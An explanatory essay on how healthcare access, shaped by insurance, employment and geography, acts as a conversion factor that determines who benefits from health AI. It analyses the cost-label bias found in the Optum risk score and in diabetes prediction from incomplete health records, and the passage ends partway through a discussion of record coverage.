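# Healthcare access as a conversion factor: how employment, insurance and geography shape who benefits from health AI

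## Conversion factors and how people come to have access to care

The capability approach is a framework that economists and philosophers use to judge how well people are able to live. In this framework, a conversion factor is a condition that determines how far a person can turn a resource into something they are able to do or be. Being able to read, for example, is a conversion factor for a book. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, argue that access to healthcare is also a conversion factor, and that it depends on others: a full-time job, health insurance, a stable income, and living near care. Access to care here means being able to get the care one needs in time, given its cost, its distance, one's working hours and the services available.

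The philosopher Emanuele Ratti (University of Bristol) and Mark Graves (AI & Faith, San Francisco) argue that developers of health AI have assumed that everyone it serves has about the same access to care. By health AI they mean software that learns from patients' data, for instance to predict who will fall ill or who would gain from extra help. Patients who lack access to care are then overlooked, and the benefit goes to those who could already see a doctor. Whether this happens with a given tool is an empirical question, and a tool that works without a doctor present may instead give people some of the access they lacked.

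### Resources, functionings and capabilities

The economist Amartya Sen set out the capability approach in the 1980s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed her own version of it. Both objected to measuring welfare by what people own or how satisfied they feel. Their alternative distinguishes resources, functionings and capabilities. A resource is a good, service or tool that a person has or could use, such as a screening test. A functioning is something the person does or is, such as having controlled blood sugar. A capability is a functioning the person is really able to achieve, whether or not they choose it.

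Ratti and Graves repeat a standard example that compares someone who fasts with someone who starves. Neither eats, so their functionings are alike in this respect, but only the person who fasts could eat. A patient who turns down a drug after discussing it with a doctor differs in the same way from one who never had a doctor to prescribe it.

Conversion factors affect how far a person can turn a resource into a capability, and Ratti and Graves sort them into three kinds. Personal factors include metabolism, reading skills and physical characteristics. Social factors include norms, gender roles and hierarchies. Environmental factors include climate and location. The usual example is a bicycle, which greatly widens what a person can do in the Netherlands, where there are cycle paths and the ground is flat, but adds almost nothing in a desert. It would also do little for a Dutch owner who had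 never learned to ride, or for a woman whose neighbours thought cycling improper.

Access to care is better understood as the combined result of social, environmental and personal factors than as any one of them. An employer's insurance plan is a social factor, a clinic being two hours away is an environmental one, and knowing which symptoms matter is a personal one.

Sen gave the general idea a compact notation in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Let x stand for the goods a person has, c for the function that turns goods into their characteristics, and f for the person's own way of converting those characteristics into doings and beings. The functionings b that the person achieves are then

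b = f(c(x))

If x is a home blood-sugar meter, its characteristic c(x) is a reading of a certain accuracy, which is the same for every owner, but f differs between owners. An owner who takes the readings to a nurse, who then adjusts the insulin dose, ends up with controlled blood sugar, while an owner with no nurse to go to ends up with only a record of high readings.

So far this describes only what a person achieves. To define capability, Sen collects every f open to the person in a set F, and every bundle of goods within their reach in a set X. The person's capability is the set of all values f(c(x)) can take for f in F and x in X. Conversion factors affect capability by making F larger or smaller.

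Ratti and Graves draw on two accounts of what f might contain, one by Jennifer Prah Ruger and one by Sridhar Venkatapuram. Ruger separates health functioning, the actual outcome, from health agency, a person's ability to pursue health goals they value and to act on their own behalf. She proposes a "health capability profile" for each person, covering the internal and external circumstances that increase or reduce health capability. Venkatapuram describes a capability to be healthy, which causally depends on the combination of a person's features and needs, their behaviour, and the social and physical conditions around them. Ratti and Graves lean towards Ruger because they think Venkatapuram neglects the freedom to choose. The choice between the accounts affects how a tool is judged, since a program that lowers patients' blood sugar but gives them no say in their treatment improves their health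 functioning without improving their agency.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a screening tool has a sensitivity of 70% in each of two patient groups, meaning it flags 70 of every 100 people with the disease who take the test. People in Group A have a 90% chance of getting the test and, if flagged, a 90% chance of getting treatment. In Group B, the chances are 60% and 50%. Assume that treatment helps everyone who gets it. These figures are hypothetical.

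| Out of 100 people with the disease | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Get the test | 90 | 60 |
| Have the disease flagged by the tool | 63 | 42 |
| Get treatment and benefit | 57 | 21 |

The bottom row is the product of three chances, which is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.567 for Group A and 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21 for Group B. Group A gets 2.7 times as much benefit as Group B, even though someone who checked the tool's accuracy in each group would find nothing wrong with it.

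Better software would not close the gap. If the developers raised sensitivity to 90%, about 73 people in Group A and 27 in Group B would benefit. Both groups would gain, but the ratio between them would stay at 2.7 and the difference would grow from 36 people to 46. Even with a perfect tool, only 30 people in Group B would benefit. With the current tool, 38 would benefit if Group B had the same chance of treatment as Group A.

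### Whether access is a conversion factor

A fairly obvious objection is that insurance looks like a resource, since a person can buy it and a government can provide it, while access to care looks like a capability, since it is something a person is able to get. Neither has much in common with climate or metabolism. If the term "conversion factor" covers insurance and access to care as well, perhaps it covers anything that helps, and then it explains very little.

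Whether something counts as a resource, a conversion factor or a capability depends on the question. Consider a warehouse worker with diabetes. If the question is whether she can see a doctor this month, access is the capability, her insurance is a resource, and the conversion factors include a clinic that accepts her plan and a shift she can swap. If the question is whether a diabetes prediction tool will help her, the tool is the resource and controlled blood sugar is the functioning. Access to a doctor who can act on the prediction is then a conversion factor, which her insurance helps her get.

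In Sen's notation, we can count insurance as one of a person's goods (x) rather than as part of how the person converts goods into achievements (f), without changing what the person achieves (b). But counting it in f lets us compare two people who have the same tool and ask why only one of them benefits, which is the comparison that matters for health AI.

Ratti and Graves do not address the objection. They state in a single sentence that access is a conversion factor, citing Ruger and Venkatapuram. But they follow Nussbaum in holding that capabilities can be separated from their surrounding conditions only for analysis, which suggests the same reply.

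The reply seems right, but it implies that "access is a conversion factor" means little until someone names the tool and the functioning. The label can also make insurance seem fixed, when a legislature can change who has it by passing a law or letting one lapse.

### How Americans get health cover

The United States has no single health insurance scheme. Employers are the largest source of insurance, for workers and often for their families. Two public programmes cover other groups. Medicare covers people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, and Medicaid, which the states run under federal rules, covers people with low incomes. Others buy a private plan, usually on a marketplace created by the Affordable Care Act of 2010, where federal tax credits pay part of the premium for those who qualify.

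In 2024, employer plans covered 53.8% of the US population, Medicare 19.1% and Medicaid 17.6%, according to the Census Bureau's *Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2025). Plans that people bought directly covered 10.7%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Census Bureau* (2025). The shares overlap because some people have two kinds of coverage.

*Health Insurance Coverage* (Briones and Cohen, 2026) gives the newest count of people without insurance. It estimates from a federal household survey that 29.8 million people, or 8.8% of the population, were uninsured when interviewed between February and June 2026. The 2025 figure was 28.0 million, or 8.3%, and the difference is within the survey's margin of error. In 2026, 12.6% of adults aged 18 to 64 were uninsured, compared with 5.6% of children and 0.7% of people aged 65 and over, nearly all of whom have Medicare.

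The Census Bureau's figure for 2025 is lower, at 7.9% or 26.7 million people (Insurance Business, *US uninsured rate holds at 7.9% for 2025*, 2026), mainly because the bureau counts differently. It treats people as uninsured only if they had no cover for the entire year, according to SHADAC (2025), a health-data centre at the University of Minnesota.

Employers offered medical benefits to 89% of full-time workers and 23% of part-time workers in March 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Benefits in the United States* (2026). Workers usually have to pay part of the premium, and 68% of full-time and 49% of part-time workers with an offer took it up. As a result, 60% of all full-time and 11% of all part-time workers were enrolled in a plan through their own job, according to the Bureau's *Table 2. Medical care benefits*. Offers varied about as much with pay as with hours.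 In the lowest-paid tenth of jobs, 31% of workers had an offer, compared with 96% in the highest-paid tenth. Some workers who decline have a spouse's plan or Medicaid, so these figures do not measure how many are uninsured.

A full-time job is a weaker guarantee than Ratti and Graves's list might suggest. In 2024, 73.8% of uninsured people under 65 had a full-time worker in the family, according to *Key Facts about the Uninsured Population* (2026) by KFF, an American health-policy research organisation. The uninsured rate was 10.1% in families with one full-time worker, 13.6% in families with only part-time workers and 14.1% in families where nobody worked. These gaps are modest, probably because Medicaid covers many people without work, while a full-time worker at a small firm may earn too much for Medicaid and not be offered insurance by the employer. Six in ten uninsured workers had an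 employer that offered no insurance to anyone.

About 16 million US workers, 10.2% of the workforce, had no health insurance at any point in 2025, according to a November 2026 report from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank (Emerson, 2026, *10% of US workers had no health insurance in 2025*). More than 10 million of them held full-time jobs all year (Common Dreams, 2026, *Report Offers Warning to Incoming Democratic Majority*).

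Where people live in the United States affects their access to care partly by determining which state's Medicaid rules apply to them. The Affordable Care Act lets states extend Medicaid to adults with incomes up to 138% of the federal poverty level, which was $20,782 for a single person in 2024, but ten states have not done so. According to KFF, the typical income limit for parents in those states is 33% of the poverty level, and most adults without dependent children cannot get Medicaid at any income. Some people there earn too much for Medicaid but too little for the marketplace tax credits. In 2025, 18.1% of working-age adults were uninsured in the states that had not expanded Medicaid, compared with 9.0% in those that had, according to the CDC's *U.S. Uninsured Rate Unchanged in 2025* (2026). A person who moves to another state can therefore lose Medicaid, and with it a conversion factor.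 From January 2027, many adults in the expansion states will also have to meet new work requirements for Medicaid.

**The end of the enhanced subsidies.** Congress increased the marketplace tax credits in 2021 and let the increase expire at the end of 2025. Marketplace enrolment then fell by 13%, from 22.1 million people in 2025 to 19.2 million in February 2026, according to KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026). Enrolment kept falling through mid-2026. The whole individual market, which includes plans bought outside the marketplace, shrank by 18%, from 25.2 million people in June 2025 to 20.5 million in June 2026, according to KFF's *Individual Market Enrollment Continues to Fall Through Mid-2026* (2026).

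The Trump administration attributes the drop to its work against fraudulent enrolment, while KFF points out that it came just as millions of people faced much higher premium payments. KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) reports that enrolment fell by 6% in states that run their own marketplaces, some of which partly replaced the lost subsidies, and by 15% on the federal marketplace. This difference fits KFF's explanation, but a crackdown on fraud in the federal marketplace could also produce it.

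The changes among people who kept their marketplace coverage are harder to attribute to fraud. Many of them moved to cheaper plans with higher deductibles (the amount a patient pays in a year before the insurer starts to pay for most care), as people do when prices rise. KFF's *The Average Marketplace Deductible Grew by About $1,000 Per Person in 2026* (2026) reports that the average marketplace deductible rose by 37%, from $2,759 to $3,786.

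It is less clear how many of those who left are now uninsured. Briones and Cohen find that marketplace cover among people under 65 fell from 6.3% to 5.4%, but their estimate of the number uninsured rose by only 1.8 million, which is within the margin of error. Some of those who left presumably found other cover. The Commonwealth Fund, a health-research foundation, found a steeper rise in the uninsured rate among working-age adults, from 8.9% in 2024 to 11.2% in 2026, according to *Uninsured Rate for Working-Age U.S. Adults Rises to 11.2%* (2026). In the federal survey, the rate is higher but rose by only about one percentage point over the same two years. The uninsured rate has probably risen, but it is still unclear by how much.

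Insurance does not fully determine who gets care. KFF found that in 2024, 38.6% of uninsured adults delayed or went without needed care or medication because of cost, as did 17.0% of adults with private insurance. Among uninsured adults, 46.2% reported not seeing a doctor or other health professional, so slightly more than half did see one. Higher deductibles will lead more insured people to put off care. *Nearly half of US adults had inadequate health insurance in 2026* (Burns, 2026) describes a survey-based report whose headline figure combines people with no insurance and people with too little. That figure is arguably more useful than a count of the uninsured alone for judging who can act on an AI tool's advice.

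### Countries with universal cover

Ratti and Graves tie their list of factors to the American context, and some of them don't apply elsewhere. A British resident does not need a job or an insurance policy to see a doctor in the National Health Service, and Canada's provinces pay for doctors and hospitals out of taxes. Universal coverage removes one large reason why two patients might benefit differently from the same AI tool, but others remain, including distance, waiting times and working hours. A patient in northern Canada may have to fly to see a specialist, a British patient may wait months for a scan or an operation, and an hourly worker may lose a day's pay to attend a free appointment. If an AI tool flags a possible cancer but the follow-up appointment is six months away, the patient has the resource but lacks much of the capability.

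### Health records and claims data

Access also shapes health AI at an earlier stage, through the data used to build it. Much of this software is trained on health records or claims data, which are created only when somebody gets care.

A health record is the electronic file that a clinic or hospital keeps on a patient, with diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and notes. New entries are added only when the patient comes in. Each institution keeps its own records, so a patient who uses two unconnected clinics may have two partial files. Claims data are the bills that providers send to insurers, with diagnosis codes and costs. They cover a patient's care across providers, which health records often fail to do, but they usually show that a test was done but not its result. They exist only for insured people who received care, so an uninsured man who goes to an emergency department will have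 a health record there but no claim.

In the invented example, both groups had 100 people with the disease, but the tool flagged 63 in Group A and 42 in Group B, and only those people would have a diagnosis on file. A developer who treated recorded diagnoses as the true amount of disease would conclude that Group B had a third less of it. A model trained on those records would repeat the error, and checking its predictions against the same records would not reveal it.

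Gaps in a record are hard to interpret even for a developer who notices them. In an example from Ratti and Graves, a patient whose test results are missing or irregular may have had no transport to the clinic, ignored medical advice, or monitored the condition carefully at home without reporting it. Statisticians call data "missing at random" when the chance of a gap depends only on things the dataset records. In that case, a developer can fill the gap using data from similar patients. But if patients have gaps because they could not get to a clinic, and the dataset contains nothing about transport or money, the filled-in values may well be wrong in the same direction for all of those patients.

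Developers can make this worse by choosing data that is easier to use. Ratti and Graves cite MEDomics, a system for organising cancer patients' data, whose developers selected patients with "high-volume, high-continuity" records. There are good technical reasons for this choice, but it favours patients who have seen doctors often and without interruption. Developers also often leave out scanned paper documents because text-recognition software makes so many mistakes with them. Ratti and Graves suspect that these documents come disproportionately from underserved areas, which is plausible, though they offer no figures.

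Nearly seven in ten uninsured adults in 2024 had been without cover for more than a year, according to KFF, and 16.3% had never been insured, so insurers hold no claims for them. Insured people who put off care do appear in claims data, but with fewer visits and smaller bills than their health would call for. If a developer uses the size of those bills to measure how ill someone is, as happened with a risk score that Ratti and Graves discuss, a patient who cannot get to a doctor will look healthy because their bills are small.

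## A risk score that used spending to stand for illness

The risk score is Impact Pro, which the American company Optum sells to hospitals. Hospitals and insurers use scores like it to choose patients for high-risk care management, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The score predicted spending, and less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The paper did not name the product, but Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019) did. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

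### How the hospital chose patients

Care management programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Predicting benefit is hard because it requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Hospitals usually simplify the problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and they buy software that predicts need.

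Obermeyer and colleagues studied a large academic hospital that used the score between 2013 and 2015. The hospital scored primary care patients for whom it shared the financial risk of care with insurers. It automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary care doctors background information and asked whether the patients would benefit from enrolling.

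The algorithm used a year of claims data: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnosis and procedure codes, medications and detailed costs. It did not use race. Its label, the outcome it was trained to predict, was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Spending was a proxy, or stand-in, for how much care the patient would need, which was what the hospital wanted to know.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

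The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. They had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, which outsiders rarely see for a commercial product, and could link each score to the patient's health records.

At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The gap in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points. Using earlier studies, the researchers translate this into a 30% difference in mortality.

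Costs, by contrast, were nearly equal for Black and White patients with similar scores. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Anyone who checked the algorithm's predictions against actual costs would have found them about equally accurate for both groups.

Both results can be true because Black patients cost less at the same level of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, and the difference was still $1,144 when the researchers held the specific conditions constant. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

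The researchers simulated the programme without this gap by replacing White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is better read as a measure of how large the gap was than as a forecast. The swaps went in only one direction, so sick White patients just below the cut-off never got in, and the simulation used patients' actual illness, which a hospital would have to predict. When the researchers retrained the model to predict illness, the rise was much smaller.

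### Calibrated for cost, wrong about need

Calibration is the match between predicted and actual values, and here the comparison is between two groups with the same score. Let R be the score, C the cost in the following year and H the number of chronic conditions, and let E stand for an average. A score is calibrated for cost across the two groups if

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White]

This means that Black and White patients with the same score go on to have the same average cost. It is calibrated for need if

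E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

The algorithm roughly met the first condition and failed the second.

In an invented example, two patients have five chronic conditions each. One keeps all her specialist appointments and costs $10,000 a year. The other often cannot leave work to attend and costs $8,200. The programme takes patients with a predicted cost above $9,000. Even if a model predicts both costs perfectly, the programme will take only the first patient, although the two are equally ill.

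Suppose the first patient belongs to a group in which each condition adds $2,000 a year, and the second to a group that spends $1,800 less at every level of illness:

C = 2,000 × H for the first group

C = 2,000 × H − 1,800 for the second group

Members of the first group pass the cut-off once they have five conditions, while members of the second need six. At the same predicted cost, the second group has 1,800 ÷ 2,000 = 0.9 more conditions on average. A model that predicted cost more accurately would not help, because it would reproduce the difference in spending more closely.

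The result changes if the model sees only diagnoses, without past spending or anything else that separates the groups. If the groups are the same size, it will predict the average of the two costs, $9,100, for everyone with five conditions, and both patients will get in. Patients with the same need now get the same score, but the cost predictions are $900 too low for one group and $900 too high for the other. As long as one group spends less at the same level of illness, a developer cannot calibrate the score to both cost and need, and has to decide which one the programme requires.

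### The case for predicting cost

The manufacturer had good reasons to predict cost. Hospitals run care management partly to save money, and the largest savings seem to come from patients with the largest future bills. Health has many dimensions and no agreed measure, whereas insurers already record what each patient costs. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (Scientific American, 2019), Ziad Obermeyer, the study's lead author, said that cost is a very efficient summary of a person's needs and is available in many datasets that require no cleaning. The choice was also standard. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

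Sometimes a model is meant to predict cost itself, rather than use it as a proxy for something else. Medicare, for example, adjusts its payments for how expensive patients are likely to be. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) introduces Franklin, a model trained to predict one-year costs for that purpose. But if a group has long received too little care, an accurate forecast of its costs will bring in less money for it, which could help keep its care inadequate.

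The argument is weaker for care management. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes save money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money this way should therefore look for patients with avoidable costs, who are not always those with the highest total costs.

### Training on a different label

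The researchers tested how much the label mattered by training three models in the same way on the hospital's data, again without race. One predicted total cost, one avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They trained the models on two thirds of the data and looked at who scored in the top 3% of the remaining third.

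| The model predicts | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of avoidable costs | Top group's share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The top group's share of all spending fell from 16.5% to 12.1%, but its share of avoidable costs, which the programme can reduce, hardly changed. The model that predicted avoidable cost captured the largest share of those costs and still selected about 50% more Black patients than the total-cost model. On these figures, even a hospital that cared only about money would have had reason to stop using total cost as its label.

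UnitedHealth Group, which owns Optum, defended the score in a statement as one of many pieces of information used to choose patients, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient (Fierce Healthcare, *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, 2019). Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how one medical centre had used it.

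In the study, 19.2% of the patients who enrolled in the programme were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and a difference that small could easily be chance. If it had chosen the patients with the most predicted conditions from the same group, the figure would have been 26.9%. So doctors who knew their patients and had extra information corrected little of the bias, if any. Administrative rules also affected who could enrol, which may have limited how much the doctors could correct.

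The manufacturer's retest largely addresses Burghard's fair point that this was a single hospital. After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the company, which repeated the work on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This was a test on past data, and in 2019 the researchers described putting an improved predictor into the commercial product only as a goal.

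### Whether the case shows a lack of access

Ratti and Graves use this study as their main example of what happens when developers ignore conversion factors. In their view, spending is a reasonable proxy for illness only among people who already have access to care, so the algorithm worked well only for people with the job, insurance, income and nearby services needed to get care.

The study cannot support every item on that list. Everyone in it was insured, 71.2% through commercial plans and 28.8% through Medicare, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the differences between them. Uninsured people have no claims, so they were not in the data, and the algorithm could not have recommended them for the programme however ill they were. This exclusion is more complete than the one the researchers measured, but it follows from how the programme was set up and is not among their findings.

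The evidence on jobs, income and distance is indirect, because the researchers compared patients by race and took their explanations for the spending gap from earlier literature. According to some of that literature, even insured patients who are poor may live far from care, lack transport, be unable to get away from work or children, or not know when a symptom needs attention. Ratti and Graves have these kinds of obstacles in mind, and the obstacles would affect Black patients more often to the extent that race and income are correlated.

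The rest of the literature is about race itself, covering discrimination, doctors' beliefs about Black patients' tolerance of pain, and the distrust that some researchers trace to the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. For reasons like these, a Black patient with a full-time job, good insurance and a clinic next door could still receive less care. These reasons fit Ratti and Graves's framework, whose social conversion factors include discriminatory norms and hierarchies, but their list of what access depends on omits them.

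The study's descriptive figures do fit a problem of access in the broad sense. Black patients had more chronic conditions on average than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but they made fewer outpatient visits a year (4.31 against 4.94) and nearly twice as many emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19). Patients would show this pattern if they struggled to see a doctor during working hours, or if they distrusted their doctor and waited until they had no choice, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

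A weaker version of Ratti and Graves's reading therefore holds up. A cost label disadvantages anyone who spends less than their illness calls for, whatever the reason. Brian Powers, one of the study's authors, made a similar point to the trade publisher HMP Global Learning Network when he included "others who incur lower costs for any given level of health" alongside Black patients. By this logic, a White farm worker who lives two hours from a clinic would also get too low a score. But the study did not measure the size of that error, which could be larger or smaller than it was for Black patients.

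This case also differs from the bicycle in the desert, whose owner at least has it, because a patient with a low score was never offered a place in the programme. The programme mainly provided nurses and extra appointments, so the people who missed out included some who already had too little access to care.

### Cost-based scores since 2019

In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators called on UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Their letter described the results as unlawful in the state, according to Fierce Healthcare. Government Technology reported the company's reply that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but it didn't settle whether cost was the right thing to predict. In July 2024 the state's financial regulator told insurers to test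 AI systems for unfair discrimination, but Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* (2024) describes guidance about underwriting and pricing, which are separate from choosing patients for extra care.

The actuarial firm Milliman tested its own product and found no such bias. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, its employees Rode and Leida (2020) examined two models that predict costs for Medicare patients. They compared 135,247 Black patients with the same number of White patients of similar ages. In the top 3% of one model's scores, White patients had an average of 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients had 21.5. Rode and Leida think one reason is that the models do not use past costs and make little use of procedure codes. This fits the invented example, in which a model that used only diagnoses gave both patients the same score.

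Another possible explanation is that Milliman's sample lacked the shortfall in spending that Obermeyer and colleagues found. Black patients in the sample cost about 7% more than White patients, with almost the same average number of conditions. Rode and Leida also acknowledge that they counted conditions from claims, which leaves out any illness that no doctor had recorded. Still, the result shows that a cost label need not produce a racial gap in every population, and that the choice of inputs may matter as well as the label.

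*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that when a model is trained on a proxy, adding an input can make its predictions of the true outcome worse, although developers often assume that more information helps. The paper advises leaving an input out if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Its example comes from criminal justice, but distance from a clinic could be a medical one. If people who live far away are sicker than their records suggest and also spend less, a cost model that includes distance will lower their scores when it should raise them.

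A model that predicts something other than cost can still perform differently across groups. UC Davis Health in California built a care-management model that predicts emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays, and Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) checked it on 114,311 patients in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*. The model overestimated risk overall because its developers had trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without such a visit, but which group it served worst depended on the measure. At the same predicted risk, Black and Hispanic patients were hospitalised more often than White patients, and people from the least healthy neighbourhoods more often than those from the healthiest. Yet at the hospital's chosen cut-off, the model flagged 51% of the Black patients who were later hospitalised, compared with 39% of the White patients and 35% of the Hispanic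 patients.

Hospital visits also reflect access to care, though sometimes in the opposite direction from spending. People who cannot see a primary care doctor may go to an emergency department for a problem that a clinic could have handled. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024) tests such visits as a label for choosing which Medicaid patients receive outreach, a choice programmes typically base on predicted cost. With this label, poor access to primary care could raise a patient's score instead of lowering it.

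*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) proposes a statistic to help developers compare possible labels and catch a bad one before anyone uses the model. The statistic is based on how well an algorithm can learn from each group's data. In the high-risk group, it differed clearly between Black and White patients when the label was total or avoidable cost, but the difference disappeared when the label was chronic conditions.

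*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before deployment, tests whether a model ranks patients by clinical need. The model's ranking must have a rank correlation of at least 0.70 with the auditor's measure of need. That measure must be independent of the label the model predicts, make sense to a clinician and come from outside the data that feed the model. Spending is not independent of the label when the model predicts spending. Rode and Leida's count of conditions would probably not qualify as outside data, since it came from claims that their own software had processed. The blood tests that Obermeyer and colleagues used fit the requirements better, although results exist only for patients who were tested. If no measure meets the requirements, the framework treats the result as information only and does not fail the model.

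In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, written testimony to a congressional committee, Obermeyer (2025) argued that the Food and Drug Administration should judge medical AI mainly by whether it predicts what its makers claim, using new data that represent the whole population. He added that only a randomised trial can show whether a tool improves patients' health. Whether a tool passes the prediction test depends on what its maker claims it predicts. Impact Pro would have passed as a predictor of cost but failed as a predictor of need, so a regulator would have to test the product for the purpose hospitals buy it for.

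Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, write that Medicaid programmes still typically choose patients by predicted cost or predicted hospital use. They instead ranked patients by how much a model estimated care management would reduce their chance of an emergency visit or hospital stay, without assuming that the patients at highest risk benefit most. Some clinics in Washington State switched to this ranking in September 2024, while others kept ranking by risk. Both rankings covered only the 30% of patients at highest risk.

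The two methods chose mostly different people, with only 20.4% overlap in the top third of the list. The patients ranked highest by predicted benefit had fewer illnesses but more insurance problems, such as a refused prescription, and more recent social difficulties, such as losing reliable access to food. A care manager can sometimes fix these failures of access. In Ratti and Graves's terms, the new ranking favoured people who lacked a conversion factor that the programme could supply.

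The reported effect was large, with 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months than the 187.5 expected (one member-month is one person enrolled for one month). This estimate warrants caution because the clinics were not randomly assigned, and all but one of the authors work for Waymark, the company that ran the programme and could profit from the algorithm. The numbers are also hard to reconcile. Care managers engaged only 31% of the patients, and the estimated reduction among those patients was 208.4 visits per 1,000 member-months, which accounts for about 64 of the 92 visits. The rest of the reduction would have had to come from people who never took part, which suggests that something else also differed between the two sets of clinics.

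## A diabetes prediction model and the records of people who put off care

Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients by race but did not establish how much of the gap they found came from trouble getting care. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, measured access to care with a patient survey. People who had put off care or struggled to pay for it had less complete electronic health records (EHRs), and a model that predicted type 2 diabetes from such records missed more of their future diagnoses. The differences in the records are mostly small. The gap in missed cases is larger, but it is based on only a few hundred diagnoses. *Nature Health* published a version of the study in 2026 as *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction*.

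### Who had trouble getting care

The patients are volunteers in All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health research programme that collects health records, surveys and genetic data. Zink, Luan and Chen studied the 134,513 participants who had answered the survey on access and had health records in the programme. The "standard care" group, 46.4% of the sample, reported no delays and no trouble affording care in the past 12 months. Another 42.9% had "cost-constrained care", meaning trouble affording it, and 34.6% had "delayed care". About 32,000 people had both problems, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

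Participants put off care because they would have had to pay out of pocket, were nervous, or could not take time off work. The survey also covered transport and childcare. These reasons are similar to the obstacles Ratti and Graves list, but the researchers tested their model on the broad groups and not on each reason, so the study cannot show whether a rigid work schedule does more damage than a high bill.

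The cost-constrained group is especially broad. It includes people who took a cheaper prescription to save money, some of whom may see a doctor every month. Others may have had trouble with costs because they were ill and getting a lot of care. After adjustment for age, 12.5% of this group said they had type 2 diabetes, compared with 7.7% of the standard-care group. If the group mixes people who rarely see a doctor with people who see one often, the study will tend to understate how much rarely seeing a doctor affects a person's records.

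### Diagnoses missing from the record

For 37 conditions, the researchers compared participants' own reports with their health records, counting a diagnosis as missing when a participant reported a condition that the record did not contain. For 29 of the 37, missing diagnoses were significantly more common among people with either access problem than among people with standard care. Among participants who reported hypertension, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of those with either access problem and 41% of those with standard care. For depression, the figures were 64% and 60%.

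People with access problems were missing 2.0 diagnoses on average, compared with 1.7 for the others, though part of that difference must come from people with access problems having reported more conditions. A regression that controlled for the condition and whether the participant reported it put the difference at only 1 percentage point. The difference doubled to 2 points when the researchers used only the most recent year of records, as many prediction models do. That makes sense because the survey asked about access problems in the past year, and an older diagnosis would already be on file.

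If 41% of people with standard care and hypertension have no record of it, most of the missing information has some cause other than putting off care. Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) suggest one such cause in *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program*. All of Us usually gets a participant's record only from the institution where that person enrolled, so it misses care received elsewhere. The researchers matched about 250,000 participants to insurance claims from 2011 to 2021 and counted the diagnoses, procedures and drugs in each source. About 59% of these fell in months when only one source showed any.

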